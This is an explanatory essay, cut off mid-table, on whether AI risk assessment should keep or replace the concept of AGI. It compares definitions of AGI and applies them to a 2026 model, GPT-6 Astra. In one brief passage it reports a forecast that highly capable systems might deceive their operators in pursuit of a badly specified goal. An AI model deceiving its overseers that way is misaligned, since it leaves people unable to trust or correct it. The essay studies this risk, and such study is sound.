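# Should AI safety keep the concept of AGI or replace it?

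## What AGI means and what risk assessment asks of a concept

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is roughly AI that matches people across most mental work. Narrow AI, by contrast, does one kind of task, like playing chess or reading X-rays. People who worry about advanced AI have expressed much of their worry in terms of AGI, including when it might arrive, what it might do, and who should build it. But people don't agree on exactly what the term covers, and the same system can count as AGI under one current definition and not under another. How much this matters depends on what the concept is used for.

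### Where the word came from

The earliest known use of the term "artificial general intelligence" is in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud of the University of Maryland. It argued that molecular manufacturing and "advanced artificial general intelligence" could set off an arms race that nuclear deterrence would not contain. Gubrud meant systems at least as complex and fast as the human brain that could acquire knowledge of all kinds, reason with it, and be used in "essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" that would otherwise need a human mind. The definition was about replacing people, who get tired, make mistakes and sometimes refuse to fight. Gubrud thought that people, more than materials or technology, had limited the pace of weapons development during the Cold War. A state with a general replacement for the human brain could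 run its mines, factories and armies without people.

The term used today comes from a book title. Around 2002 Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a collection on broadly capable AI under the working title "Real AI", which Goertzel thought too controversial. In *Who coined the term "AGI"?*, Goertzel recalls that he emailed friends for a better title and that Shane Legg, a researcher who had once worked for him, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". *Why We Don't Have AGI Yet* (2023) credits Goertzel, Legg and Peter Voss together. Goertzel heard about Gubrud's paper only some years later. He did not much like the phrase and listed weaknesses in all three words, including "general", since no real system is totally general.

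The book's contributors complained that their field had turned away from its original goal. John McCarthy had coined "artificial intelligence" in 1955 for machines that think and learn as people do. That proved very hard, and in the 1970s and 1980s most researchers turned to special-purpose programs. Pei Wang (2007), in *Artificial General Intelligence*, an online introduction to the field, reports that many AGI researchers use "AGI" to mean what "AI" originally meant, with the G added to distinguish it from the problem-specific work that had taken over the label. But Joanna Bryson, who was working in AI at the time, describes the new term as "a pejorative" in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*. She says it divided researchers into those doing meaningful work and those supposedly making no progress, although many of the narrow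 projects later helped the whole field advance.

About forty people attended the first AGI workshop in 2006. They had no agreed definition of AGI, which does not seem to have bothered them. Wang and Goertzel later described the precise definition as a question for the field itself to work out as research progressed. That is a good attitude for a research community, just as biologists have studied life without first agreeing on what it is.

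Companies then adopted the term, and it came to matter more. OpenAI's charter, published in April 2018, states the company's mission as ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity, and defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This definition drops Gubrud's comparison with the brain and is based only on what the systems can do in the economy. OpenAI's *Our vision for the future of AGI* instead describes AGI as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans". That is a different test, since a system could be smarter than most people and still need somebody to run it. *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), the chief executive's restatement of what guides the company, keeps AGI in the mission but does not define it. Other firms have been no more exact. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta has admitted to having no "one-sentence, pithy definition".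 Hanna and Bender (2025) quote him in *The Myth of AGI* as evidence that the term is a vague signifier, convenient for people who want to raise capital and avoid accountability.

In September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, and its president, Greg Brockman, ended the press briefing with the words "Welcome to the AGI era". Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, said that AGI had arrived. The AGI Society, which grew out of the research community that had popularized the term, pointed out in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) that neither of them named a definition or a test, and that no generally accepted test exists.

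### Superintelligence and consciousness

People tend to confuse AGI with two other ideas. In *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* (2026), Musser quotes Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, complaining that many people who say "AGI" now mean superintelligence, or are asking whether the machine has a soul.

Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly all mental work. AGI, as usually understood, has similar breadth but performs at about the human level. Generality is the range of tasks a system can do, and it can vary separately from how well the system does each one. A pocket calculator is superhuman at arithmetic but can do nothing else, while the first large language models would attempt almost anything that could be put into words and did much of it badly. The researchers who popularized "AGI" fully expected it to lead to superintelligence (Goertzel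 calls the human level "an arbitrary point"), but that is a forecast, not part of the definition. The difference in level matters for risk because an argument about a machine that can outthink every living person may fail for one that matches a competent office worker.

The line is less clear in practice. Gubrud had already noticed that a machine that merely reproduced human intelligence would probably surpass human capability, because it would not tire, would have direct access to fast calculation and databases, and could be copied without twenty years of schooling. A million such machines, each only as capable as a competent office worker, could together do things that one worker could not.

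Consciousness, meaning whether a system has experiences, is easier to separate. Gubrud explicitly set it aside in the 1997 paper, writing that the systems did not have to be "conscious" or have any other trait irrelevant to their use. Goertzel and Pennachin avoided the older phrase "strong AI" partly because the philosopher John Searle had used it for a claim about whether machines have minds. A machine could plan a battle without being conscious, and a conscious machine might be harmless. Whether machines have experiences affects how people ought to treat them, which is a serious but separate question.

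### What a risk assessment does

Risk assessment in engineering and public health follows a few standard steps. If a town stores chlorine to treat its water, for example, an assessor names the hazard, a toxic gas under pressure, and then traces a path from the hazard to harm, such as a valve corroding and the wind carrying the escaped gas to the houses downhill. The assessor then estimates likelihood and severity, meaning how often such valves fail and how many people the gas would reach. The assessor also fixes in advance what triggers a response, such as a sensor reading at which workers shut off the supply and start an evacuation. Someone also has to explain all this to the people who live downhill.

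These steps require different kinds of terms. "Toxic gas" is good enough for naming the hazard, but an alarm has to be set to something measurable, such as a concentration in parts per million, which would mean nothing to most of the residents. Applying the steps to advanced AI gives four jobs that people might want a concept like AGI to do: forecasting, describing a threat, triggering action and informing the public.

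Risk assessment involves estimating likelihood, so it needs concepts that work in forecasts. "A 30% chance of AGI by 2030" is useful only if two forecasters who disagree about it have the same event in mind, and if someone can tell afterwards whether the event happened. The event should also be worth forecasting. The date on which an AI system passes a particular quiz may be easy to check but reveal very little about danger.

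Describing a threat means naming the hazard and tracing how it leads to harm, so the concept has to pick out whatever causes the harm. Gubrud used the concept of AGI this way from the start. In the 1997 paper, the danger comes from replacing people in every role that war requires. The *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018), a survey of early research on making AGI safe, describes a different mechanism. It adopts Legg and Marcus Hutter's definition of intelligence as an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". It argues that if two agents with conflicting goals share an environment and one is significantly more intelligent in this sense, that one will typically succeed and the other will fail. Precision matters less here than in forecasting, since a rather vague concept can still describe a threat correctly. Even a precise concept will misdescribe the threat if it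 tracks the wrong property, and people dispute whether breadth is the right one.

People must be able to tell at the time whether a trigger has been met, even if they stand to lose money by the answer, and it must be met before the harm occurs. OpenAI's charter promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, the company would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. It gave as a typical condition "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". This trigger is a forecast of AGI, so anyone applying it must know what would count as success, estimate the probability of success within two years, and judge the rival's values. That probability depends on the definition of AGI. Suppose one executive takes AGI to cover only work done at a computer and puts the chance at 70%, while a colleague includes physical work and puts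 it at 10%. They could agree about every technical fact and still disagree about whether the company must stop competing. Altman's 2026 principles do not repeat the promise. The law faces the same difficulty, and Wang told Scientific American that a regulation to fit all the definitions of AGI is "simply impossible".

The Astra release shows another kind of trigger. OpenAI's framework sets capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which the company must respond. It slowed the release to add safety testing after finding that the model's hacking skills could reach the level it calls "critical". According to *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (Axios, 2026), a model at this level can potentially find and exploit unknown weaknesses across well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. Brockman's talk of an AGI era, about the same model, led to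 no comparable response. When reporters asked whether this was a formal declaration, he replied that the term no longer had a contractual trigger attached, as it once had in an agreement with Microsoft, and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to a report quoted by the commentator M.G. Siegler. A label triggers only the duties people attach to it, and OpenAI had attached duties to "critical" and removed them from "AGI", so this case does not show that only thresholds can work as triggers.

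Informing the public is the use of the concept that specialists are most likely to forget. Voters, workers and legislators should be able to understand it roughly correctly without training. The term AGI is short and already widely known, but it misleads readers who take it to mean a conscious machine. Names can mislead in this way. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, says that some participants in the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, where the field began, wanted to call the field "complex information processing". Scientific American speculates that under a name like that, people would be slower to see machines as human or to fear an apocalypse. That may be right, but if there is something to fear, a duller name would also have warned people less effectively.

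The four jobs conflict with one another, as the alarm setting and the leaflet for residents do in the chlorine case. A definition narrow enough to serve as a trigger may leave out most of what makes a threat dangerous, and one that the public understands may be useless for scoring forecasts. Anyone who calls AGI a good or bad concept therefore needs to say what it is good or bad for, and any proposal to keep or change it has to address all four jobs.

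### Changing a concept on purpose

Philosophers call this kind of inquiry conceptual engineering. It involves assessing concepts by how well they serve their purposes, and then improving, replacing or dropping them. A familiar case comes from astronomy.

In August 2006 the members of the International Astronomical Union, or IAU, met in Prague and voted on what a planet is. In the solar system, they decided, a planet is a body that orbits the Sun, has enough mass for its own gravity to pull it into a nearly round shape, and has "cleared the neighbourhood around its orbit". Pluto fails the last condition, so it became a "dwarf planet" and the count fell from nine to eight. Yet a draft resolution earlier that month would have kept Pluto and also admitted the asteroid Ceres, Pluto's moon Charon and a recently discovered body then known as 2003 UB313, as Schilling reported in *Planets and Dwarf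 Planets*. That makes twelve. The solar system had not changed between the draft and the vote. Astronomers largely agreed about the orbits and the shapes, and what they were choosing was which differences to mark with a word. The vote did not end the argument either. *Pluto Demoted*, a report by Space.com, records complaints that the new definition was ambiguous, and an objection from Alan Stern, who led NASA's mission to Pluto, that the 424 astronomers voting were less than 5% of the profession. (Who has the authority to change a concept is a question for AGI too.)

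A concept is a way of sorting things, and a word is a label for it. Either can change without the other. The IAU, for example, kept the word "planet" and changed the concept. Both kinds of change have happened in AI. Most researchers came to work on something narrower but still called it "artificial intelligence", and Goertzel's circle then introduced "AGI" as a new label for the old ambition. Ray Kurzweil, meanwhile, was using "strong AI" for nearly the same thing. So a company could remove the term "AGI" from all its documents and still sort systems exactly as before, or keep the term and change what it means by it without saying so.

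What makes a new concept better than an old one? The philosopher Rudolf Carnap gave an influential answer in 1950. Carnap called the procedure explication, and described its task as "transforming a given more or less inexact concept into an exact one", in the words that the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes. A good explication meets four criteria:

- *Similarity*: the new concept stays close enough to the old one to take over its work.
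- *Exactness*: explicit rules govern its use.
- *Fruitfulness*: it lets people state more that is general and true. Carnap had scientific laws in mind.
- *Simplicity*: it is as simple as the other three criteria allow.

These criteria are not equally important. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Rudolf Carnap* explains that similarity keeps the new concept on the same subject, the other criteria make the change worthwhile, and simplicity matters only once the rest are satisfied. The new definition of "planet" does well on similarity, since it keeps eight of the old nine planets. It is more exact than customary usage, though how clear a planet's neighbourhood must be is debatable. Its fruitfulness depends on whether bodies that dominate their orbits have more in common than bodies that are merely round. Carnap did not think that more precision is always better. He allowed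 that some psychological concepts may have no good numerical replacement, so a coarser, comparative one would be more fruitful. Intelligence could well be one of these concepts.

Borrowing these criteria for AI safety is complicated because risk assessment is mostly practical, while Brun (2016) characterizes explication as re-engineering concepts for theoretical purposes and distinguishes it from re-engineering them for other purposes. Fruitfulness here has to mean better forecasts, more accurate descriptions of threats, triggers that activate when they should, and less public confusion. The consequences of applying the concept also matter. Reclassifying Pluto had very few, but when a contract or law contains the word "AGI", a finding that a system qualifies may move money or stop a project. A definition that looks excellent on paper can then work badly because someone has a strong reason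 to bend it.

We can leave a defective concept alone, revise it, replace it or abandon it. Astronomers revised the concept of "planet". They could instead have left it to custom, as geographers more or less do with "continent", replaced it with separate terms for round bodies and for bodies that dominate their orbits, or abandoned it and listed masses and orbits. Leaving a concept vague can be a deliberate choice, and Wang notes that some researchers regard the vagueness of AGI as "a feature, not a bug".

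### The question and four answers

People who assess the risks of advanced AI disagree about whether to keep the concept of AGI and what to use in its place. Some would keep it but define it better, so that forecasts and warnings refer to the same thing and people can check whether it has arrived. Others would abandon it. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) urges researchers to do so when they set their goals. Others would replace it with thresholds for the capabilities that seem most directly dangerous, such as how long a system can work without human help, how much of AI research it can do by itself, and whether it could help someone make a biological weapon. Still others accept the term in general talk, as long as people use thresholds to make decisions.

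## The main definitions of AGI and what each says of one system

All four answers start from the complaint that people mean different things by AGI. Researchers' and companies' written definitions differ mainly in what they measure, which may be tasks, mental abilities, paid work, learning efficiency or the reward a system collects. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) sorts definitions in much the same way. Two definitions that both use the term "human-level" belong in different families if one measures finished tasks and the other measures how efficiently a system learns. GPT-6 Astra, the model behind the claims of September 2026, is a good system to try these definitions on because much of the test data on it is public.

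### Breadth and level of performance

Google DeepMind's "Levels of AGI" is a grid. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, rate a system's performance compared with people separately from its generality, which they count as the range of tasks on which it reaches a given level. Above level 0, "No AI", there are five levels of performance:

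- *Emerging*: equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better.
- *Competent*: at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults.
- *Expert*: at least the 90th percentile.
- *Virtuoso*: at least the 99th percentile.
- *Superhuman*: better than everyone.

Each level has a narrow and a general version. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, is a "Virtuoso Narrow AI", while the language models of about 2024 are "Emerging AGI". "Competent AGI", which corresponds to what most people had previously meant by AGI, has to do as well as the median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks but doesn't need a body.

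To place a system on the grid, you would choose the tasks, test both the system and a sample of skilled adults on each, and find the highest level the system reaches on most of them. Morris and colleagues discussed what future benchmarks would need but did not choose the tasks. You would also have to decide what share of the tasks counts as "most". Suppose a system is at the 95th percentile on 60% of the tasks and at the 10th percentile on the rest. If "most" means more than half, the system is an Expert AGI, but if it means four-fifths, the system is not even Competent. In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) object that the grid makes generality all or nothing, and they propose five degrees of it.

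### A profile of mental abilities

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. It divides these abilities into ten domains using the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed over more than a century by giving people many different mental tests and working out which scores rise and fall together. Each domain is worth 10 points, and a system is AGI if it scores 100%.

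| Domain | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

The domains divide into narrower abilities. General knowledge, for instance, covers common sense, science, social science, history and culture, worth two points each. GPT-5's zero is for the ability to learn from recent experience and retain what was learned, as a new office worker does in the first week of a job.

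Hendrycks and colleagues chose equal weights to prioritize breadth. If long-term memory storage counted for 30% and the other nine domains shared the remaining 70% equally, GPT-5 would score about 44% instead of 57%. The weights affect a system's measured progress but not whether it qualifies as AGI, because under any weights it reaches 100% only with full marks in every domain. The choice of domains and the difficulty of the tests do affect whether it qualifies.

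Google DeepMind has since produced its own profile. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) list ten "faculties", including attention, social cognition and metacognition, which is a system's knowledge and control of its own thinking. They would report the percentage of a sample of adults that the system outperforms on each faculty, without adding up the results. They describe what it would mean for a system to be above the median or at the 99th percentile on all ten, but don't say which would count as AGI. They think existing tests are too weak to produce a reliable profile, with large gaps in attention, learning, metacognition and social cognition.

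### Paid work

OpenAI's charter gives no method for testing whether an autonomous system outperforms people at most economically valuable work. An assessor would have to list the kinds of paid work, decide how much each counts, and check whether the system does it better than people do without someone operating it. Drivers, cleaners and shop assistants count for a lot if each worker is weighted equally, while weighting by wages gives more importance to lawyers and programmers. A system that can only work at a computer might therefore meet the definition when work is weighted by wages but not when it is weighted by number of workers.

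This is also a much harder test than matching one well-educated adult, since no adult can do the work of a surgeon, a plumber and a tax lawyer. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore describe their definition as about "human-level AI, not economy-level AI". Scores on office tasks are weak evidence that a system passes the economic test, and Aguilera Briones treats the question as undecided until there is evidence of AI substituting for labor.

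### Efficiency in learning new skills

The AI researcher François Chollet rejects all scores for finished tasks as measures of intelligence. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) summarizes his 2019 argument that benchmarks measure skill, which a developer can produce with enough training data without giving the system any general ability to reason. Similarly, someone who has memorized the answers to ten thousand chess problems may be helpless at a new game. Chollet therefore proposes measuring how much experience a system needs before it can do something unfamiliar.

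Chollet began the ARC tests as an attempt to measure this. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the foundation's definition of AGI as the ability to "acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can". In ARC-AGI-3, the third version, the system plays turn-based games that come without instructions. It has to explore, work out the rules, guess the goal, and plan how to reach it. ARC Prize first tried the games on about 500 members of the public. The human baseline for each level is the median number of actions among the people who finished it. A system that needs fewer actions is more efficient by this measure.

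The tests have not stayed hard for long. The best of 1,455 teams in the 2025 contest scored 24% on ARC-AGI-2, the previous version (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026, *ARC Prize 2025*). Astra scores 95% on the same version.

### Reward over all computable environments

In 2007 Legg and Hutter turned their definition of intelligence, as success at achieving goals across many environments, into a formula:

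Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), where the sum runs over every environment μ in the set E

- *π* is the agent, meaning a rule that picks the next action from everything that has happened so far.
- *μ* is an environment, meaning anything that responds to actions with observations and rewards. A game of noughts and crosses is one, and so is a simulated stock market.
- *E* is the set of all environments that a computer program could generate, as long as the total reward in each is never more than 1.
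- *V(π, μ)* is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in that environment.
- *K(μ)* is the length in bits of the shortest program that generates the environment.
- *Υ* (upsilon) is the agent's score.

The term 2^(−K(μ)) halves an environment's weight for each extra bit in the shortest program that describes it, so an environment whose program is ten bits longer counts about a thousandth as much. An agent therefore scores well by doing well in many environments, especially simple ones.

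This is the most exact of the definitions, but nobody can calculate it, because no procedure finds the shortest program for every environment and the sum has infinitely many terms. The lengths also depend on the programming language, so choosing a language is also a choice about which environments matter. The formula ranks agents but sets no score at which AGI begins. Researchers have tried to build usable versions, such as José Hernández-Orallo and David Dowe's "anytime" test, which generates interactive environments by computer and suits agents of very different speeds and abilities.

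Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, argues that anyone who claims a system is general must state the set of tasks, how often each comes up, what counts as success, and how much time, computing power and outside help the system gets. Otherwise the claim is undefined. Even with these specified, people can summarize the same results differently. Suppose a system does 90% of the tasks perfectly and fails completely at the rest. Its average score is 0.9, but the highest score it reaches on at least 95% of the tasks is zero. Majumdar also proves that no computable procedure can correctly certify AGI for every possible system. This is less damaging than it sounds, because the same is true of almost any interesting fact about what programs do, and engineers still test particular programs.

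### What people said about Astra and what the tests found

Greg Brockman told reporters on 3 September 2026 "I think we're there" but left readers to decide for themselves, according to *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (Constantin, 2026). He was less definite before the launch in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, where he called AGI "this blurry thing" and said that the model to cross most people's threshold might be the previous one, Astra or the next one.

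On 6 September, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, posted "AGI has arrived" in reply to the head of the company that built OpenAI's data center in Texas. According to The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026), Nvidia had put $30 billion into OpenAI in February, and OpenAI trained Astra on more than 100,000 Nvidia chips. It was Huang's second such announcement of the year, and TechSpot noted that the first cited the popularity of AI agents such as OpenClaw. The psychologist Gary Marcus, one of Hendrycks's co-authors, replied that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions". Huang's commercial interest doesn't make his claim false, but no one could check it without a definition.

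On 10 September, the AGI Society tried to check it anyway by comparing Astra's published results with the tests that researchers have proposed for general intelligence since Alan Turing's imitation game of 1950. Astra had scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems; 72.6% on a test of computer use; and 57.2% on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert questions. For the imitation game and the Lovelace Test, which requires a machine to create something its designers cannot explain, the Society had only evidence from earlier GPT models. It added that nobody had directly evaluated Astra on other proposed dimensions of intelligence.

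The Society also warned against combining the achievements of different systems. OpenAI had just announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, but a stronger internal model had found the proof. Astra had only formalized and checked it.

The result that drew the most attention was on ARC-AGI-3, where Astra has two scores because ARC Prize ran it with two harnesses. A harness is the software around a model that passes it each turn of the game and stores what it keeps. In the standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, Astra could carry forward only the notes it chose to write, and it scored 62.7%. In the other, which uses features OpenAI built for its own models, Astra kept its private reasoning from one turn to the next and condensed older material to save space. It scored 99.9%, faster and for less money. Both are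 Astra's best scores across several settings for how long it thinks. With both runs at the maximum setting, the scores were 62.7% and 98.6%, so nearly all of the gap comes from the harness.

The same effect had appeared in July, when OpenAI tripled its earlier results by changing two harness settings (*How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*, 2026). Burnell and colleagues compare crediting a model for its harness to concluding that a person has become more intelligent after getting a calculator. They still recommend testing the whole system, because that is what people will use, and they recommend giving the human participants the same tools.

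### The verdicts

| What the definition counts | What a system must do | Is Astra AGI? |
|---|---|---|
| Breadth and level of performance | Reach a stated level on most cognitive tasks | Yes at "Emerging", no verdict at "Competent" |
| Ten domains of mental ability | Score 100% | Probably no |
| Paid work | Outperform people at most economically valuable work | No verdict |
| Efficiency in learning | Acquire any human skill as efficiently as a human | No |
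| Reward over all computable environments | There is no cut-off | No verdict possible |

Weaker models had already reached "Emerging AGI" by 2024, so Astra clearly qualifies. It may well be "Competent" too. Very few skilled adults could do what it does in mathematics, but nobody has compared Astra with a sample of skilled adults on a representative set of tasks.

The "probably no" on mental abilities is an inference, because the AGI Society's summary of the evidence on Astra includes no score on the ten domains. Astra would fail if it lost a single point, and it would most likely lose one on long-term memory storage. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, describes a feature that lets the model keep notes during long coding sessions and search its earlier work. But Hendrycks and colleagues want to measure the underlying ability, not a strategy that compensates for its absence, so they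 might give the notes no credit.

OpenAI's own figures don't show whether Astra outperforms people at paid work, because they compare it only with other models. Astra scored 41.4% on AutomationBench, a test of professional tasks, while the company's previous model scored 18.1%.

The "no" on learning comes from ARC Prize, which believes that a future AGI should be able to solve ARC-AGI-3 in the standard harness. Astra did not solve it there, though in OpenAI's harness it used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. Even a perfect score would not have produced a "yes", because ARC Prize said when it launched the test that a top score would not prove AGI. The test's games also have fixed rules and definite endings, unlike most of life. By mid-November, ARC Prize listed a newer OpenAI model at 100% and models from Google and Anthropic above 97%.

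Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* classifies Astra as AGI. The consultancy's criteria, published a year earlier, were learning new skills, collaborating, and building software tools. It judged that Astra barely met its standard for the first of four stages.

The definitions give conflicting results for Astra, much as they did for the weaker systems of 2024 and 2025. Aguilera Briones used evidence from those years to examine the claim that the systems of the time were AGI because they outperformed a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The claim held under the definitions based on task performance but not under those based on mental abilities or on learning, and the economic test was inconclusive. Aguilera Briones did all the scoring alone, so these results are one person's reading.

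### Four defects

People who call AGI a bad concept may be complaining about any of four things, which do different amounts of damage.

One is vagueness, the lack of a sharp boundary. Nobody can say at what percentage a system starts to outperform people at "most" work. Nearly all ordinary words are vague in this way and still useful. "Heavy rain" has no exact threshold, but people know when to take an umbrella. We would expect a vague concept to leave Brockman unsure which of three successive models crosses the line. His doubt hardly matters for describing a threat, since neighbouring models are likely to pose similar dangers. Vagueness does cause problems for triggers and for forecasts that somebody has to score, but the people who write them can choose an exact threshold.

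A precise threshold still leaves close cases. Majumdar proves that a very small change in the mix of tasks can make a system no longer count as AGI. Swapping 1% of the tasks for others moves an average score by at most one percentage point, so it can change the status of only those systems near the threshold. Altering every task slightly is a bigger concern, because a system may solve a puzzle and fail at a near copy of it.

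Ambiguity, where a term has several distinct meanings, is worse. Google DeepMind and Forrester both use the phrase "competent AGI". DeepMind means a system that matches the median skilled adult across most cognitive tasks, while Forrester means one that works within a specific domain under close supervision, which DeepMind might well class as narrow. A reader told that competent AGI has arrived could be badly misled about what exists. Most ambiguous words, such as "bank", cause no trouble because context settles the meaning. But the rival meanings of AGI turn up in the same conversations, and OpenAI alone has published two.

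The ambiguity of "AGI" does the most harm to forecasts. Aguilera Briones cites a survey in which AI researchers gave a median date of 2047 for machines that do every task better and more cheaply than workers, but 2116 for the full automation of labor. People have used "AGI" for both. Either date may now be much too late, but the 69-year gap is far larger than most disagreements about the technology. Ambiguity also undermines public information and any trigger that uses the term without defining it. Writers can avoid the problem by stating which meaning they intend.

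Another problem is that one label covers many dimensions. "Intelligent" does too, but it works well enough for people because their abilities tend to go together. Somebody with a large vocabulary, for example, is usually also better than average at puzzles. AI systems are much more uneven. GPT-5 had full marks for mathematics and none for long-term memory storage. A system with those two scores reversed would also get 57%, but any dangers it posed would be quite different.

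Using a single label is mostly a problem when describing threats, because causing harm depends on particular abilities. OpenAI rated Astra's hacking skills "critical" without needing to know how well it recognizes music. In public discussion, a single label is less of a problem as long as people don't take it for a full description, and it can still be accompanied by detailed results.

The last defect is that the choice of tasks hides value judgements. Aguilera Briones points out that "better than the average human at cognitive tasks" leaves open which humans, which tasks, and under what conditions. The definitions above compare systems with skilled adults, a well-educated adult, a representative sample of adults who finished secondary school, or members of the public who completed a game. A system that beats the average adult at tax law may be worse than every tax lawyer. "Economically valuable"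 work leaves out bringing up one's own children. Each of these choices reflects a view about what matters, though none is a mistake. Aguilera Briones compares AGI with what the philosopher W. B. Gallie called essentially contested concepts, which are terms from art, politics and morality that competent speakers keep disagreeing over because the terms express approval as well as describe something. If the comparison is right, more test results will not end the argument over AGI.

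Ordinary words contain value judgements as well. A weed is a plant that somebody doesn't want, and gardeners manage perfectly well with the word because they mostly want the same things. Risk assessment can't do without such judgements either, since calling one harm more severe than another is one. They become harmful when readers take them for measurements, and above all when a definition serves as a trigger and the people who chose the tasks gain from the result. (Aguilera Briones proposes an audit for such cases.)

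The choice of harness is a judgement of this kind. Astra's two ARC scores are both precise and correct, but they suit different purposes. The 62.7% score is better for comparing companies' models fairly. The 99.9% score matters more for assessing danger, because a person who wants to misuse a model will use whatever software gets the most out of it.

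## The case for keeping AGI and defining it better

People who want to keep the concept of AGI agree that its definitions conflict. They think the remedy is a better definition, used consistently, because governments and companies will need to know how close machines are to matching people across all kinds of mental work, whatever term is used.

### Moving goalposts

Hendrycks and colleagues complain that AGI is "a constantly moving goalpost". People once thought that playing chess well required human intelligence, but when a machine did it, many decided that chess had been a poor test. Without a fixed definition, a company can lower the bar to announce AGI early, and a sceptic can keep raising it, without either admitting the change. Nor can anyone tell how far current systems are from AGI.

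Workarounds can hide gaps in a model's abilities. A model that can't retain what it learns may seem to remember a project if someone gives it all the documents again each time. Hendrycks and colleagues call this a "capability contortion". They think it is inefficient and fails on tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated context. Anyone who mistakes it for real memory will expect AGI too soon. The distinction matters less for judging present danger, since a model with an effective workaround can do as much harm as one with the real ability, but it helps predict where a system will fail.

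People sometimes move the goalposts for AGI because they have learned that a test was poor. Chess turned out to need much less general intelligence than people had supposed, so they were right to drop it as a test. A definition that nobody could revise would preserve such mistakes. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore fix a list of abilities but let evaluators use the best tests available at the time. Morris and colleagues want a "living benchmark" to which testers keep adding tasks. Both approaches should keep the definition stable while the tests improve, although a new task can also make the standard harder to meet without anyone saying so.

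### From "warm" to temperature

Carnap's account of explication supports this project philosophically, and temperature is the best precedent. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Carnap noticed that scientific concepts often begin as simple categories ("warm"), become comparisons ("warmer than") and end as numbers (25 degrees). On a cold morning a metal railing feels colder than the wooden fence beside it, but a thermometer gives the same reading for both. People learned to trust the thermometer over their hands, partly because temperature, unlike the feeling of warmth, appears in the gas laws. The vagueness of "warm" was not a good reason to stop studying heat. DeepMind's levels would make AGI a comparative concept, and the ten-domain score would make it a numerical one.

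Carnap also allowed a new concept to depart from clear uses of the old one, as when biologists stopped counting whales as fish. A better definition of AGI may therefore exclude a system that many people call AGI, or include one that they don't.

But temperature was unusually well suited to measurement. Early mercury and alcohol thermometers, marked to agree at the freezing and boiling points of water, disagreed somewhat in between. Physicists could resolve the disagreement because both thermometers were responding to a single quantity, and they eventually had a theory of it. Tests of AI disagree far more, we have no comparable theory for deciding which to believe, and the unevenness of AI systems makes it doubtful that the tests measure a single quantity.

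A score can still be useful without a scientific law behind it. To calculate the Apgar score, doctors give a newborn 0, 1 or 2 points for each of five signs, including heart rate and breathing, and add them up. The equal weights are a convention, but a very low total goes with a higher risk of death. Nobody has yet shown a comparable link between an AGI score and harm. Burnell and colleagues say researchers still have to establish how the ten faculties they list relate even to performance in real work.

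### Principles, levels and risks

Morris and colleagues compared nine earlier definitions and drew from them six principles for a usable one:

- *Capabilities, not processes*: what counts is what a system can do, whether or not it thinks like a person or is conscious.
- *Generality and performance*: a system has to do many things and do them well.
- *Mental tasks, not physical ones*: AGI needs no body, but it must be able to learn new skills and to tell when it should ask for help.
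- *Potential, not deployment*: a system qualifies once it can do the tasks, even if nobody has put it to work.
- *Realistic tasks*: tests should resemble things that people value in real life, even if those are harder to score.
- *Levels, not a single endpoint*: each level should have its own tests and its own list of risks.

The fourth principle matters most for deciding when to act. If AGI meant a machine that had already replaced a certain share of workers, a government that waited for AGI would act only after those workers had lost their jobs.

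The sixth principle connects the definition with risk. Morris and colleagues expect the dangers below "Expert AGI" to come mostly from how people use the systems. They expect mass job losses at the Expert level. From "Virtuoso AGI" upwards, they think extreme dangers become most likely, such as a system that outperforms its operators and deceives them in pursuit of a badly specified goal. Some risks shrink at higher levels because more capable systems make fewer mistakes.

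They then add a separate scale for autonomy, which describes how people and the system share the work:

| Level of autonomy | How the work is shared | Abilities that probably make it workable | Examples of new risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Tool | A person controls the task and hands over routine parts | Competent Narrow AI | People lose skills; established industries suffer |
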